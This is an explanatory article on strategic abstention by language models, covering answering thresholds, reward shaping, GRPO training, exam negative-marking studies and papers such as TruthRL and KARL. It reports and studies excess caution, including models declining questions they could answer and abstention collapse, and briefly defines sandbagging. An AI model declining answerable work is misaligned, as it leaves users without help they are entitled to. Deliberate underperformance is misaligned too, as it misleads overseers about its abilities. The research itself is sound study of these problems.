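# Strategic abstention by AI agents, and the excess caution that reward shaping can cause

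## When not answering pays better than answering

Strategic abstention is declining to answer a question or take an action because declining scores better than trying. The score may come from the marking scheme of an exam, a list of points in an AI system's instructions, or the reward a developer uses in training. Long before large language models, Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of labelling it, and engineers have continued to build classifiers with this "reject option". Interest in the subject revived with large language models because they often state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is to give a model a higher score for admitting ignorance than for guessing wrong.

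With this remedy, an agent can learn to decline questions it would have answered correctly. An agent here means a language model, or a system built around one, that answers questions, runs searches or uses software tools. Developers then adjust the reward, for instance by penalizing each refusal. Yet the adjusted agent often ends up more cautious than its ability and the stakes warrant, a tendency called conservatism bias. This is surprising because a penalty for refusing should make an agent answer more often.

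### What "strategic" covers

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. The survey places it on a spectrum, from a plain "I don't know" to a reply that says the model doesn't know but guesses anyway. It also distinguishes three reasons to abstain. The query may have no good answer, because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know. The model may not know enough. Or an answer may conflict with human values, as when someone asks for help hurting people.

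Safety refusals are based on that conflict with values and are not strategic abstention in the sense used here. Correct instructions for making a poison are worse than incorrect ones, so a model has no reason to supply them just because it is likely to be right.

Honest uncertainty is harder to distinguish from strategic abstention, since an agent that declines to answer for the sake of its score is usually unsure as well. Uncertainty depends only on what the agent believes, while strategic abstention also depends on how answers are scored. Someone who is 60% sure of a country's capital stays 60% sure when the penalty for a wrong answer doubles, but may well stop answering. Under a good scoring rule, abstaining scores better than answering only when the agent is too unsure to justify the risk of a wrong answer.

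An agent that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, gives up points it could have earned, typically to look less capable than it is. Strategic abstention differs because the agent abstains to get the best score available.

The word "strategic" here describes the incentive and doesn't imply a conscious plan, as when biologists speak of a plant's reproductive strategy. Training can make a model abstain more often because abstentions scored better than attempts, even if the model never reasons about its score. A model may also abstain often for reasons unrelated to its score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions, with a stated scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and t for abstaining. With t at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain"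 raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made abstaining far more attractive, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Most of this abstention was therefore not strategic, because it came from the prompt's wording and hardly depended on the reward.

Moon also applied a check that doesn't require knowing a model's beliefs. An agent that follows the rule and has fixed beliefs cannot decline a question when the reward for abstaining is low, then answer the same question when that reward is higher. Without the extra line, individual models made decisions inconsistent with the rule and fixed beliefs on up to 40% of questions. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is responding to an incentive. Better evidence comes from changing the reward and checking whether the model's behaviour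 changes with it.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a scoring rule pays +1 for a correct answer, takes away L points for a wrong one, and pays a for abstaining, where a negative value of a is a charge. An agent whose probability of being right is p can expect p − L(1 − p) from answering, and gets a for certain by abstaining. Answering pays better when

p(1 + L) − L > a, which rearranges to p > (L + a)/(1 + L).

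The right-hand side is the answering threshold. When abstaining earns nothing (a = 0), it reduces to L/(1 + L), which Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Machine-learning papers often write Chow's rule in costs instead of points. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the classifier should choose a label only when that label's probability exceeds 1 − c. In points, abstaining scores 1 − a less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + L less. Dividing both by 1 + L sets the cost of an error to 1 and gives c = (1 − a)/(1 + L), so 1 − c is the threshold above.

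Different scoring rules can set the same threshold for answering. A model should be 75% sure before answering if errors lose 3 points and abstaining earns nothing, if errors lose nothing and abstaining earns 0.75, as in the wording Moon tested, or if errors lose 1 point and abstaining earns 0.5. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold of one half for the three-way reward common in training, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining. They also describe a variant in which the user states a risk level t and abstaining earns 2t − 1, which makes the threshold exactly t when errors lose 1 point.

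At one extreme, abstaining scores the same as an error (a = −L), so the threshold is zero and answering is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. This is why *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) describes ordinary accuracy scoring as an encouragement to guess. At the other extreme, abstaining scores the same as a correct answer, so the agent never has a reason to answer.

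For example, suppose an agent faces 100 questions under a rule with L = 1. It has a 0.9 chance of being right on 40 of them, 0.6 on another 30, and 0.2 on the last 30, and it knows its chance on each question. Its expected score from answering is 0.8 points per question in the 0.9 group, 0.2 in the 0.6 group, and −0.6 in the 0.2 group.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered | Expected correct | Precision | Points from answers | Points including payments |
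|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 70 | 54 | 77% | 38 | 38 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 32 | 50 |
| −0.7 | 0.15 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 | 20 |

When abstaining neither earns nor loses points, the agent answers the 70 questions it is more likely to get right than wrong and expects 38 points. If abstaining earns 0.3 points, the agent also skips the 0.6 group, where an answer is worth only 0.2 points on average. If abstaining loses 0.7 points, the agent answers everything, because guessing in the 0.2 group loses an average of only 0.6 points per question. It then expects 20 points. If it had still abstained on the 30 hard questions, it would have expected 17 points, which is the original 38 minus 21 in penalties.

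Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are correct. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, explain that neither figure is useful alone, because a system can raise its precision by answering only the easiest cases. In the middle row of the table, for example, precision rises from 77% to 90%, but the agent gives up 6 points under the original stakes, which offer no reward for abstaining.

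A developer can set a threshold without assigning a score to abstention. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared assigning a loss to rejection with two alternatives: capping the average loss on accepted answers while maximising coverage, and guaranteeing some coverage while minimising that loss. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of policy, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. A developer who asks for 95% precision is therefore also choosing a confidence threshold, generally one below 95%, because the easy questions raise the average. In the table's first row, precision is 77% although the agent answers questions on which it is only 60% sure.

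Under the formula, lowering a always lowers the threshold for answering, whatever the penalty for errors. A perfectly rational agent that is penalized for abstaining will therefore answer more questions, and if the penalty is large enough, it will guess. If a real agent is too cautious after such an adjustment, the abstention penalty alone cannot be the reason. The agent may underestimate its chances of being correct, or something else in the reward may favour abstaining. Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that maximizes expected reward.

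### From payments to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) says that developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then use reinforcement learning against a reward.

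Many experiments on abstention use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses from the model and computes each one's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct "and less like the others."

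In a group of eight responses to one hard question, two might be correct, four wrong and two abstentions. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.83, so the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.5, the wrong ones −0.9 and the abstentions +0.3. The update therefore favours abstaining, even though abstentions receive zero reward, because attempts at this question averaged below zero. Over many such groups, the model shifts towards abstaining where attempts mostly fail and towards answering where they mostly succeed, without needing to represent the threshold.

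That is how things should go, at least. Two features of GRPO complicate it.

When every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward. This happens, for example, when a model abstains in all eight responses in a group. A model that has stopped attempting a kind of question therefore gets no evidence that it could now answer it. Changing the reward for abstention does not help, since all eight responses still get the same reward.

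The division by the standard deviation is the other complication. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, left it out of their main experiments and note that including it moves the threshold. Che and colleagues work out an extreme case in which seven of eight responses are abstentions worth 0 and one is a wrong answer. Whether the penalty for the error is 1 point or 4.5, the division rescales it so that the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6. A lone correct answer gets about +2.6. The size of the penalty therefore has no effect in this case, and a developer who chose a penalty of 4.5 to demand 82% certainty is training the model to answer at anything above 50%. This distortion makes the model too bold when L is above 1, so it cannot explain excess caution there, but it does show that the effective reward can differ from the written one.

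Training objectives usually contain one more term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model that training started from. The developer multiplies this divergence by a small coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward term, which discourages large departures from the reference model for the sake of higher reward. The DeepSeek team periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model so that the penalty would not restrict training too much over runs that could last thousands of steps.

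A penalty for drifting from the starting model could in principle preserve its caution or boldness. Che and colleagues calculate the penalty's effect for a simplified learner whose chance of answering can be adjusted separately for each question. For this learner, training without group normalisation brings the log-odds of answering to their starting value plus the expected gain from answering divided by β. With β at 0.01 and a gain of 0.2 points, as for the 0.6 group in the example, the log-odds rise by 20, enough to turn a near-certain abstainer into a near-certain answerer. The starting model's tendencies persist only close to the threshold, where the gain is tiny. Real models share parameters across questions, so what they learn on hard questions spreads to easy ones, and this reassuring result can fail. At worst, training ends in abstention collapse, with the model declining nearly every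 question.

### Why a payment for abstaining moves the best policy

Reward shaping, in the broad sense, means adding to or changing the training reward to steer what an agent learns. It has a mixed reputation. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells a well-known case in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle learned to collect a shaping reward by riding in circles.

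Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The developer gives every state of the task a number, its potential, and at each step rewards the agent with the change in potential (with the later value discounted if the task discounts future rewards). Riding in a circle returns the bicycle to its starting potential, so without discounting the extra rewards around the loop cancel. More generally, the extra rewards over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every episode ends at the same potential, that sum is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result to the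 full set of reward changes that leave optimal policies intact.

For a question-answering agent with a search tool, the developer might assign a potential of 2 to an unanswered question, 5 to a question for which the agent has found a relevant document, and 0 to the end of the episode. An agent that finds the document and then answers receives shaping rewards of +3 and −5, for a total of −2. An agent that abstains at once also receives −2. The shaping may speed up learning by rewarding a useful search early, but it gives neither course a lasting advantage.

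Unlike potential-based shaping, a reward *a* for abstaining does not cancel out, because only episodes that end in abstention receive it. It raises the threshold for answering by a/(1 + L), usually on purpose. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning, gives a fixed reward for doing so, and uses the size of that reward to control the abstention rate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning the abstention reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Changing this reward changes the task, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not rule out an optimal policy that is more cautious than the developer intended.

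### Testing for excess caution

An agent that declines many questions may be too cautious or may know little. Evaluators can find out which by making it answer the questions it declined and measuring its accuracy. If its accuracy is above the answering threshold, it was too cautious. In the example with no reward for declining, the agent declines the 30 hard questions. When forced to answer them, it gets about 6 right, or 20%, which is below the 50% threshold, so it was right to decline.

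Those 6 questions count as false refusals, meaning that the agent abstained but could have answered correctly. Yet no sensible policy would have avoided these refusals. A count of false refusals is therefore of little use without the number of errors that answering would have caused.

Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a penalty for errors. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, across 500 held-out questions that it was good at, fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. For most of those questions, they could show statistically that its accuracy remained above the threshold.

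However, average accuracy on the declined questions can hide excess caution. Suppose the agent in the example wrongly declines the 0.6 group as well as the 0.2 group. If it is forced to answer all 60 questions, it gets 24 right, or 40%, which is below the threshold even though half of the questions were worth answering. An average above the threshold is therefore good evidence of excess caution, but an average below it is mostly inconclusive unless the experimenter can sort the declined questions by difficulty or by the agent's own confidence.

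Whether an agent is too cautious also depends on the threshold used to judge it. An agent trained with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining declines questions it would get right 60% of the time, because its training threshold is 65%. If users' stakes put the threshold at 50%, the agent is too cautious for them, and the abstention reward is the cause. If the agent had instead got 80% of the declined questions right when forced to answer, its accuracy would be above both thresholds and the reward could not explain its caution. One would then have to look at the agent's estimate of its own ability or at the training process.

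The test has practical limits because forcing an answer means changing the prompt, and Moon found that a model's answer to the same question can differ between prompts, enough to distort comparisons between its decisions and its confidence. The test also doesn't apply to safety refusals, which aren't about correctness. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a related measure, rejection quality, which compares the error rate on declined cases with the overall error rate. It shows whether an agent declines the right sort of question but not whether it declines too many, and it gives a misleadingly high score to a system that rejects only a few hopeless cases.

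Raw accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is the figure that papers report most often and the one that takes the most care to interpret. The agent in the example has an accuracy of 60% if it answers everything and 54% if it abstains perfectly under the three-way reward. The 6-point difference comes from lucky guesses, which the agent could get only by also giving 24 wrong answers. If it declines the 0.6 group too, its accuracy falls to 36%, and excess caution accounts for 18 of the 24 points lost relative to answering everything. The score falls by only 6 points, from 38 to 32, because answering those 30 questions would also have produced 12 errors.

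## Exam candidates and AI models told the penalty for a wrong answer

Exams gave people a reason to abstain long before developers gave language models one. Many multiple-choice exams use negative marking, where a wrong answer loses a fraction of a point and a blank scores zero. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012) describes the rule used at the time by the SAT, a US college-entrance exam. Each question had five options, and candidates earned one point for a correct answer and lost a quarter of a point for a wrong one. With a loss L of 0.25, the answering threshold L/(1 + L) was 20%, which is also the chance of picking the right option blindly. Candidates therefore gained nothing on average from a blind guess, but answering raised their expected score once they could rule out even one option.

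### Candidates who skip questions worth answering

Baldiga tested whether people follow that logic. 406 people took a test of 20 history questions from SAT practice papers, with points worth 50 cents each. The penalty for a wrong answer was a quarter of a point for 304 participants, and the other 102 had no penalty. Baldiga removed one wrong option from every question, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right and gained a sixteenth of a point on average even with the penalty. Anyone who wanted the highest expected score should have answered every question.

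Participants then accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same stakes and known odds, which measured their willingness to take risks. Finally, they answered all 20 questions again, without the option to skip, and put a probability on each answer. This let Baldiga measure what they knew about the questions they had skipped.

Without a penalty, all but one person answered every question. With one, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84. Women who took the test with no mention of the SAT skipped the most, an average of 3.68 questions, compared with 2.00 for men in the same version. Both averages fell by nearly half when the experimenter presented the questions as SAT material.

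Women knew slightly less of the material than men (11.9 correct against 12.7 when they had to answer everything), but after allowing for what each person knew, a woman was still more than twice as likely as a man to skip a given question. Men and women were about equally confident in their answers. Women were more averse to risk in the gambles, but according to the 2014 journal version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, risk preferences explain less than half of the gap in skipping. People who skipped scored lower than people with the same knowledge who didn't. Not all of this skipping was a mistake about the odds, since a risk-averse person may knowingly trade some expected points for certainty.

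Chile's Council of Rectors, which represents the country's universities, used to deduct a quarter of a correct answer's points for each wrong answer in the national admission tests. It proposed ending the deduction for the 2014 tests, and its later notice, *Single Public Admission System PSU Essays with curricular adjustments*, confirmed that only correct answers would count. In *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020), Coffman and Klinowski found that women skipped many more questions than men before the change. Removing the penalty shrank that gap and also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among strong candidates and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

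A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes, such as the curriculum adjustments that the notice mentions. An earlier mistake in Chile came closer to isolating the effect of the penalty. According to the Council of Rectors' *Liceo de San Bernardo* notice, 439 students took the language test with instructions that mistakenly said wrong answers would not be penalized, and they left significantly fewer questions blank. These students were not chosen at random, but the instruction was what made their test different.

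It is less clear who loses most from negative marking. In *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey Biel analysed about 10,000 maths tests in which half the questions gave a point for a blank, and women left more of those questions blank than men did. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna found that women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk in Turkey's university entrance exam, but that this had little effect on scores. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, also using Turkish admissions data, finds that women skipped more questions than men only in the quantitative track, and that men in that track skipped more in literature. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues found that women answered fewer questions than men in a professional exam, though the differences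 varied between groups.

By contrast, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports on a final exam for more than 500 students at a Spanish university, in which the questions that carried a penalty were chosen at random. Women outscored men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. The gender gap therefore depends on the setting, but the response to a penalty is strong. People told they will lose points for wrong answers leave more questions blank, including some they would gain by answering.

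### Right-or-wrong grading and the case for stating the penalty

Most of the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. With no penalty for a wrong answer, the answering threshold is zero. A model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure, so developers who tune their models to climb the rankings will favour guessing. They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination cannot outweigh this as long as the main benchmarks reward guesses.

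They propose changing how those benchmarks score answers and stating the rule in each question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. A mistake loses 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75 and 9 points when t is 0.9. Substituting t/(1 − t) for L in the threshold formula gives t, so the instruction matches the scoring. Stating the threshold also makes the test fair, since the model would otherwise have no information about how much caution the examiner wants.

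The proposal works as a test however models behave, but it would work as a remedy without retraining only if models acted on a penalty stated in the prompt.

### What models do with a stated penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave that kind of prompt to eleven of the most capable models at the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. The questions came from the benchmarks GSM8K (school maths), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. A control version offered "I don't know" without mentioning any penalty. To maximize its expected score, a model would have to answer only when more than 50% sure at the lowest penalty and more than 99% sure at the highest.

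On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. On MedQA, they never abstained in about 70,000 responses, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. Even at the 6% error rate, a model that answers every question under the 100-point penalty loses about 5 points per question on average, while declining every question would lose nothing.

On GPQA, by contrast, GPT-4o declined 4.9% of questions with no stated penalty and 20.8% with a 100-point penalty, while DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both models were right to decline more often, but they still answered far too many questions. Accuracy on GPQA ranged from 24% to 74% across models, so few answers can have deserved 99% confidence.

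Two features of the test weaken its conclusion. At a penalty of 1 point, a model that is usually right should answer nearly everything, so only the results at higher penalties are very informative. The prompt also told models to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward", which may have encouraged them to answer. Moon's experiment with one added line shows how much such wording can matter. But wording alone is unlikely to explain some of the responses. Given an ambiguous problem about salaries and a 5-point penalty, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then gave a wrong figure anyway.

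That response may mean that models can tell when they are unsure but don't act on it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by asking models to state their confidence and decide whether to answer or abstain. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points and measured how often a model's decision matched the one its stated confidence implied. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the share of matching decisions at penalties of 10 points or more ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Explicitly telling models to use their confidence in deciding made almost no difference.

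Wang and colleagues then used a simple rule outside the model to decide when to abstain. It abstained whenever the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. All ten models scored better this way. GPT-5-nano's score, for example, rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

However, none of the ten scored above zero, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was far too high. Qwen3-Next in thinking mode gave an average confidence of 94%, which differed from its actual accuracy by about 82 percentage points. A 10-point penalty sets the threshold for answering at 91%, so many of this model's decisions to answer were consistent with its stated confidence, and its main fault was overconfidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode still answered, even though its average confidence of 76% was well below the threshold. Stating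 the penalty more clearly in the prompt would not fix either fault.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the three-way reward as a scoring rule in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions and an index that runs from −100 to 100. At its launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Every other model would have done at least as well by declining every question, which scores zero. The leading models of the time therefore abstained too little for a rule that deducts only as much for an error as it awards for a correct answer. Because the benchmark doesn't vary the penalty, it can't show whether models abstained in response to the scoring.

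### Skipping when there is nothing to protect

An informal experiment posted on an online forum seems to show the opposite tendency. The experimenter gave chatbots 20 very hard puzzles, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. When the chatbots could skip up to ten puzzles for zero points, most skipped two or three. With no option to skip, they attempted all 20. Skipping could not raise their score, because a wrong answer scored the same as a skip and any attempt had some chance of success. Baldiga's participants who faced no penalty were in the same position, and together they skipped only one question.

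The author attributed the skipping to training on human feedback, partly because a base version of Llama, which lacked that training, never skipped. The design can't support this conclusion because it included only one base model. Base models also follow instructions unreliably, so that model's failure to skip is weak evidence about why the chatbots did. In addition, a language model wrote the puzzles, and the post gives approximate numbers instead of results for each model.

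A simpler explanation is that the chatbots took the offer of skips as a hint to use some. The number they used rose and fell with the number on offer, which fits this explanation and would be odd for a model applying a fixed confidence threshold. The author also reported that chatbots skipped the puzzles they rated hardest. That suggests some sensitivity to difficulty, but a model could do this under either explanation. If the result holds up, it is a small case of excess caution when wrong answers carry no penalty. It isn't strategic abstention, because the chatbots gave up chances to score and got nothing in return.

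### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also built the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer, with a further deduction for replies in the wrong format. They trained a separate model for each value of L using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the distorting division by the standard deviation.

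Their first set of runs used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With L at 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With L at 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the models declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. With L at 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300, while the model continued to decline nearly all the hard ones. With L at 20, the run ended in abstention collapse.

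A second set of runs used a 4-billion-parameter model and the two hardest levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems:

| Penalty L | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

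The first increase in the penalty, from 0 to 1, nearly halved the errors and lowered correct answers by less than one percentage point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, lowered errors by 2.5 points and correct answers by 19 points, which is worthwhile only if errors really are that harmful.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored all five MATH models under all five penalties to see whether the model trained with a given penalty did best under it. The model trained without a penalty did best when there was none, averaging 0.89 points per question, but it averaged −0.20 when the penalty was 10. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.39 under that penalty. The model trained with the matching penalty did best in three of the five cases. In the other two, the model trained with the next lower penalty did best, by 0.01 points or less, so any excess caution at those settings was slight and may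 have been noise.

They also checked how the model trained without a penalty did on the problems that the other models declined. It solved 34% of those that the L = 1 model usually declined, below the 50% threshold, and 75% of those that the L = 10 model usually declined, below the 91% threshold. Declining was therefore right on average, but the second average covers 878 problems, many of which may have been worth answering.

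Results on individual logic puzzles suggest that some abstentions were excessively cautious, in a setting where abstaining earned nothing and nobody had adjusted the reward to limit such caution. The model trained without a penalty solved three of the puzzles in 98–100% of attempts, yet the model trained with a penalty of L = 10 declined them about 70–80% of the time. Even the L = 1 model, which should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, declined 53% of attempts at a puzzle that the unpenalized model solved 84% of the time. These puzzles are chosen examples, and the comparison relies on a different model's ability rather than forcing the cautious models to answer. The models often gave lack of time as their reason for abstaining, and 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read mentioned time or effort. The prompt may have contributed, since it told models to reply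 "I don't know" if they couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens.

Asking again recovered much of the lost coverage. When the researchers repeated each puzzle until the L = 1 model answered, up to 64 times, its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About 79% of the added answers were therefore correct, well above the 50% threshold. The first refusal often reflected an unlucky line of reasoning more than a limit of the model's ability. Repeating the question uses more computation, however, and the 79% figure overstates how accurate forced first answers would be, because it counts only attempts in which the model chose to answer.

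The models trained with different penalties can also work as a chain, in which the most cautious model goes first and passes any problem it declines to the next. On MATH, a chain of all five answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts by the unpenalized model did slightly better, at 91.1%, but needed about ten times as many queries.

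Kalai and colleagues' proposal calls for a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states, which would make a separate model for each penalty unnecessary. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty at random between problems and stating it each time. The training mostly taught the model a general level of caution. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained only with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better.

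Their medical experiment compared stating a penalty in the prompt with training on one. Before penalty training, a small model declined 6.6% of questions when the prompt stated a 1-point penalty and 5.9% when it stated a 5-point penalty. Models trained separately with those penalties declined roughly 46% and 93%. Without such training, models showed only a weak tendency to abstain to protect their scores, and did so at a fraction of the rate the penalty warranted. The tendency was clearest in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat on hard science questions. The models in the two prompting studies all came out before 2026, so newer ones may respond better. Developers had to include the penalty in the training reward to make the tested models' abstention rate depend on it.

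## Factual questions: rewarding "I don't know" and then limiting it

A model that can't recall a name or a date can rarely work it out by reasoning for longer, so factual questions suit a reward that allows "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on such questions with GRPO and the three-way reward of +1, −1 and 0. Other researchers then found the same reward could make a model decline most questions, and they proposed ways to limit this. KARL penalizes abstaining on questions the model seems able to answer, and TIAR varies the value of abstaining with the question's difficulty.

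### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied up to 50 web pages with each question. A larger language model compared the answers with reference answers. They also repeated the training with other payments for abstaining, including −1, which treats an abstention as an error. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

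| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 |

The model trained with the three-way reward made less than half as many errors as the untrained model and was more accurate. Per 100 questions, it gave 3.7 fewer correct answers than the model that had no reason to abstain, but also 20.1 fewer wrong ones.

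Changing the reward for abstaining also shifted the model's behavior roughly as the threshold formula predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 removed 9.7 answers per 100 questions, of which 6.1 (63%) had been correct. These answers were therefore worth giving at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%. Lowering the reward from 0 to −0.5 added 8.6 answers per 100 questions, only about 13% of which were correct. On this benchmark, penalizing abstention produced guessing, and the three-way reward left no obvious excess caution to correct. These percentages are estimates because they come from net differences between separately trained models.

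The grader mattered more than the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A likely reason is that such a checker rejects correct answers whose wording differs from the reference. Attempts then seem to fail more often than they do, so a model trained on those verdicts becomes too cautious even though its reward hasn't changed.

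Supervised training can also cause excess caution, even without a reward. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used the supervised method R-Tuning, which trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it failed in all 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, the model declined 91.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, although it had solved 83% of them before. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% of the same problems.

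An independent test supports the view that most of TruthRL's abstentions are sensible. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied TruthRL to three models and three sets of factual questions. Before this training, the models had wrongly answered an average of 84.3% of the questions they later declined. The researchers then withheld the original models' least confident answers until those models answered as many questions as the TruthRL versions. With a good measure of confidence, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. Its advantage came from better answers, with a net gain over the original models of about 5 correct answers per 100 questions it answered.

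Zhang and colleagues also retrained TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining and found that its coverage barely changed. This conflicts with the table above, where coverage ranged from 66% to 85% as the reward for abstaining fell from +0.5 to −0.5. The way GRPO normalises rewards is one reason the size of this reward may matter less than expected.

### How early training favours abstaining

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the three-way reward in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, without giving it any documents. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model soon stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose steadily. Under the three-way reward, its abstention rate rose quickly while its accuracy fell.

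To find the cause, they sampled eight responses to each question from untrained models and sorted these groups of eight by the kinds of response they contained. A model can learn about abstaining from a group only if the group mixes abstentions with other responses. The most common mixed groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups GRPO always favours abstaining.

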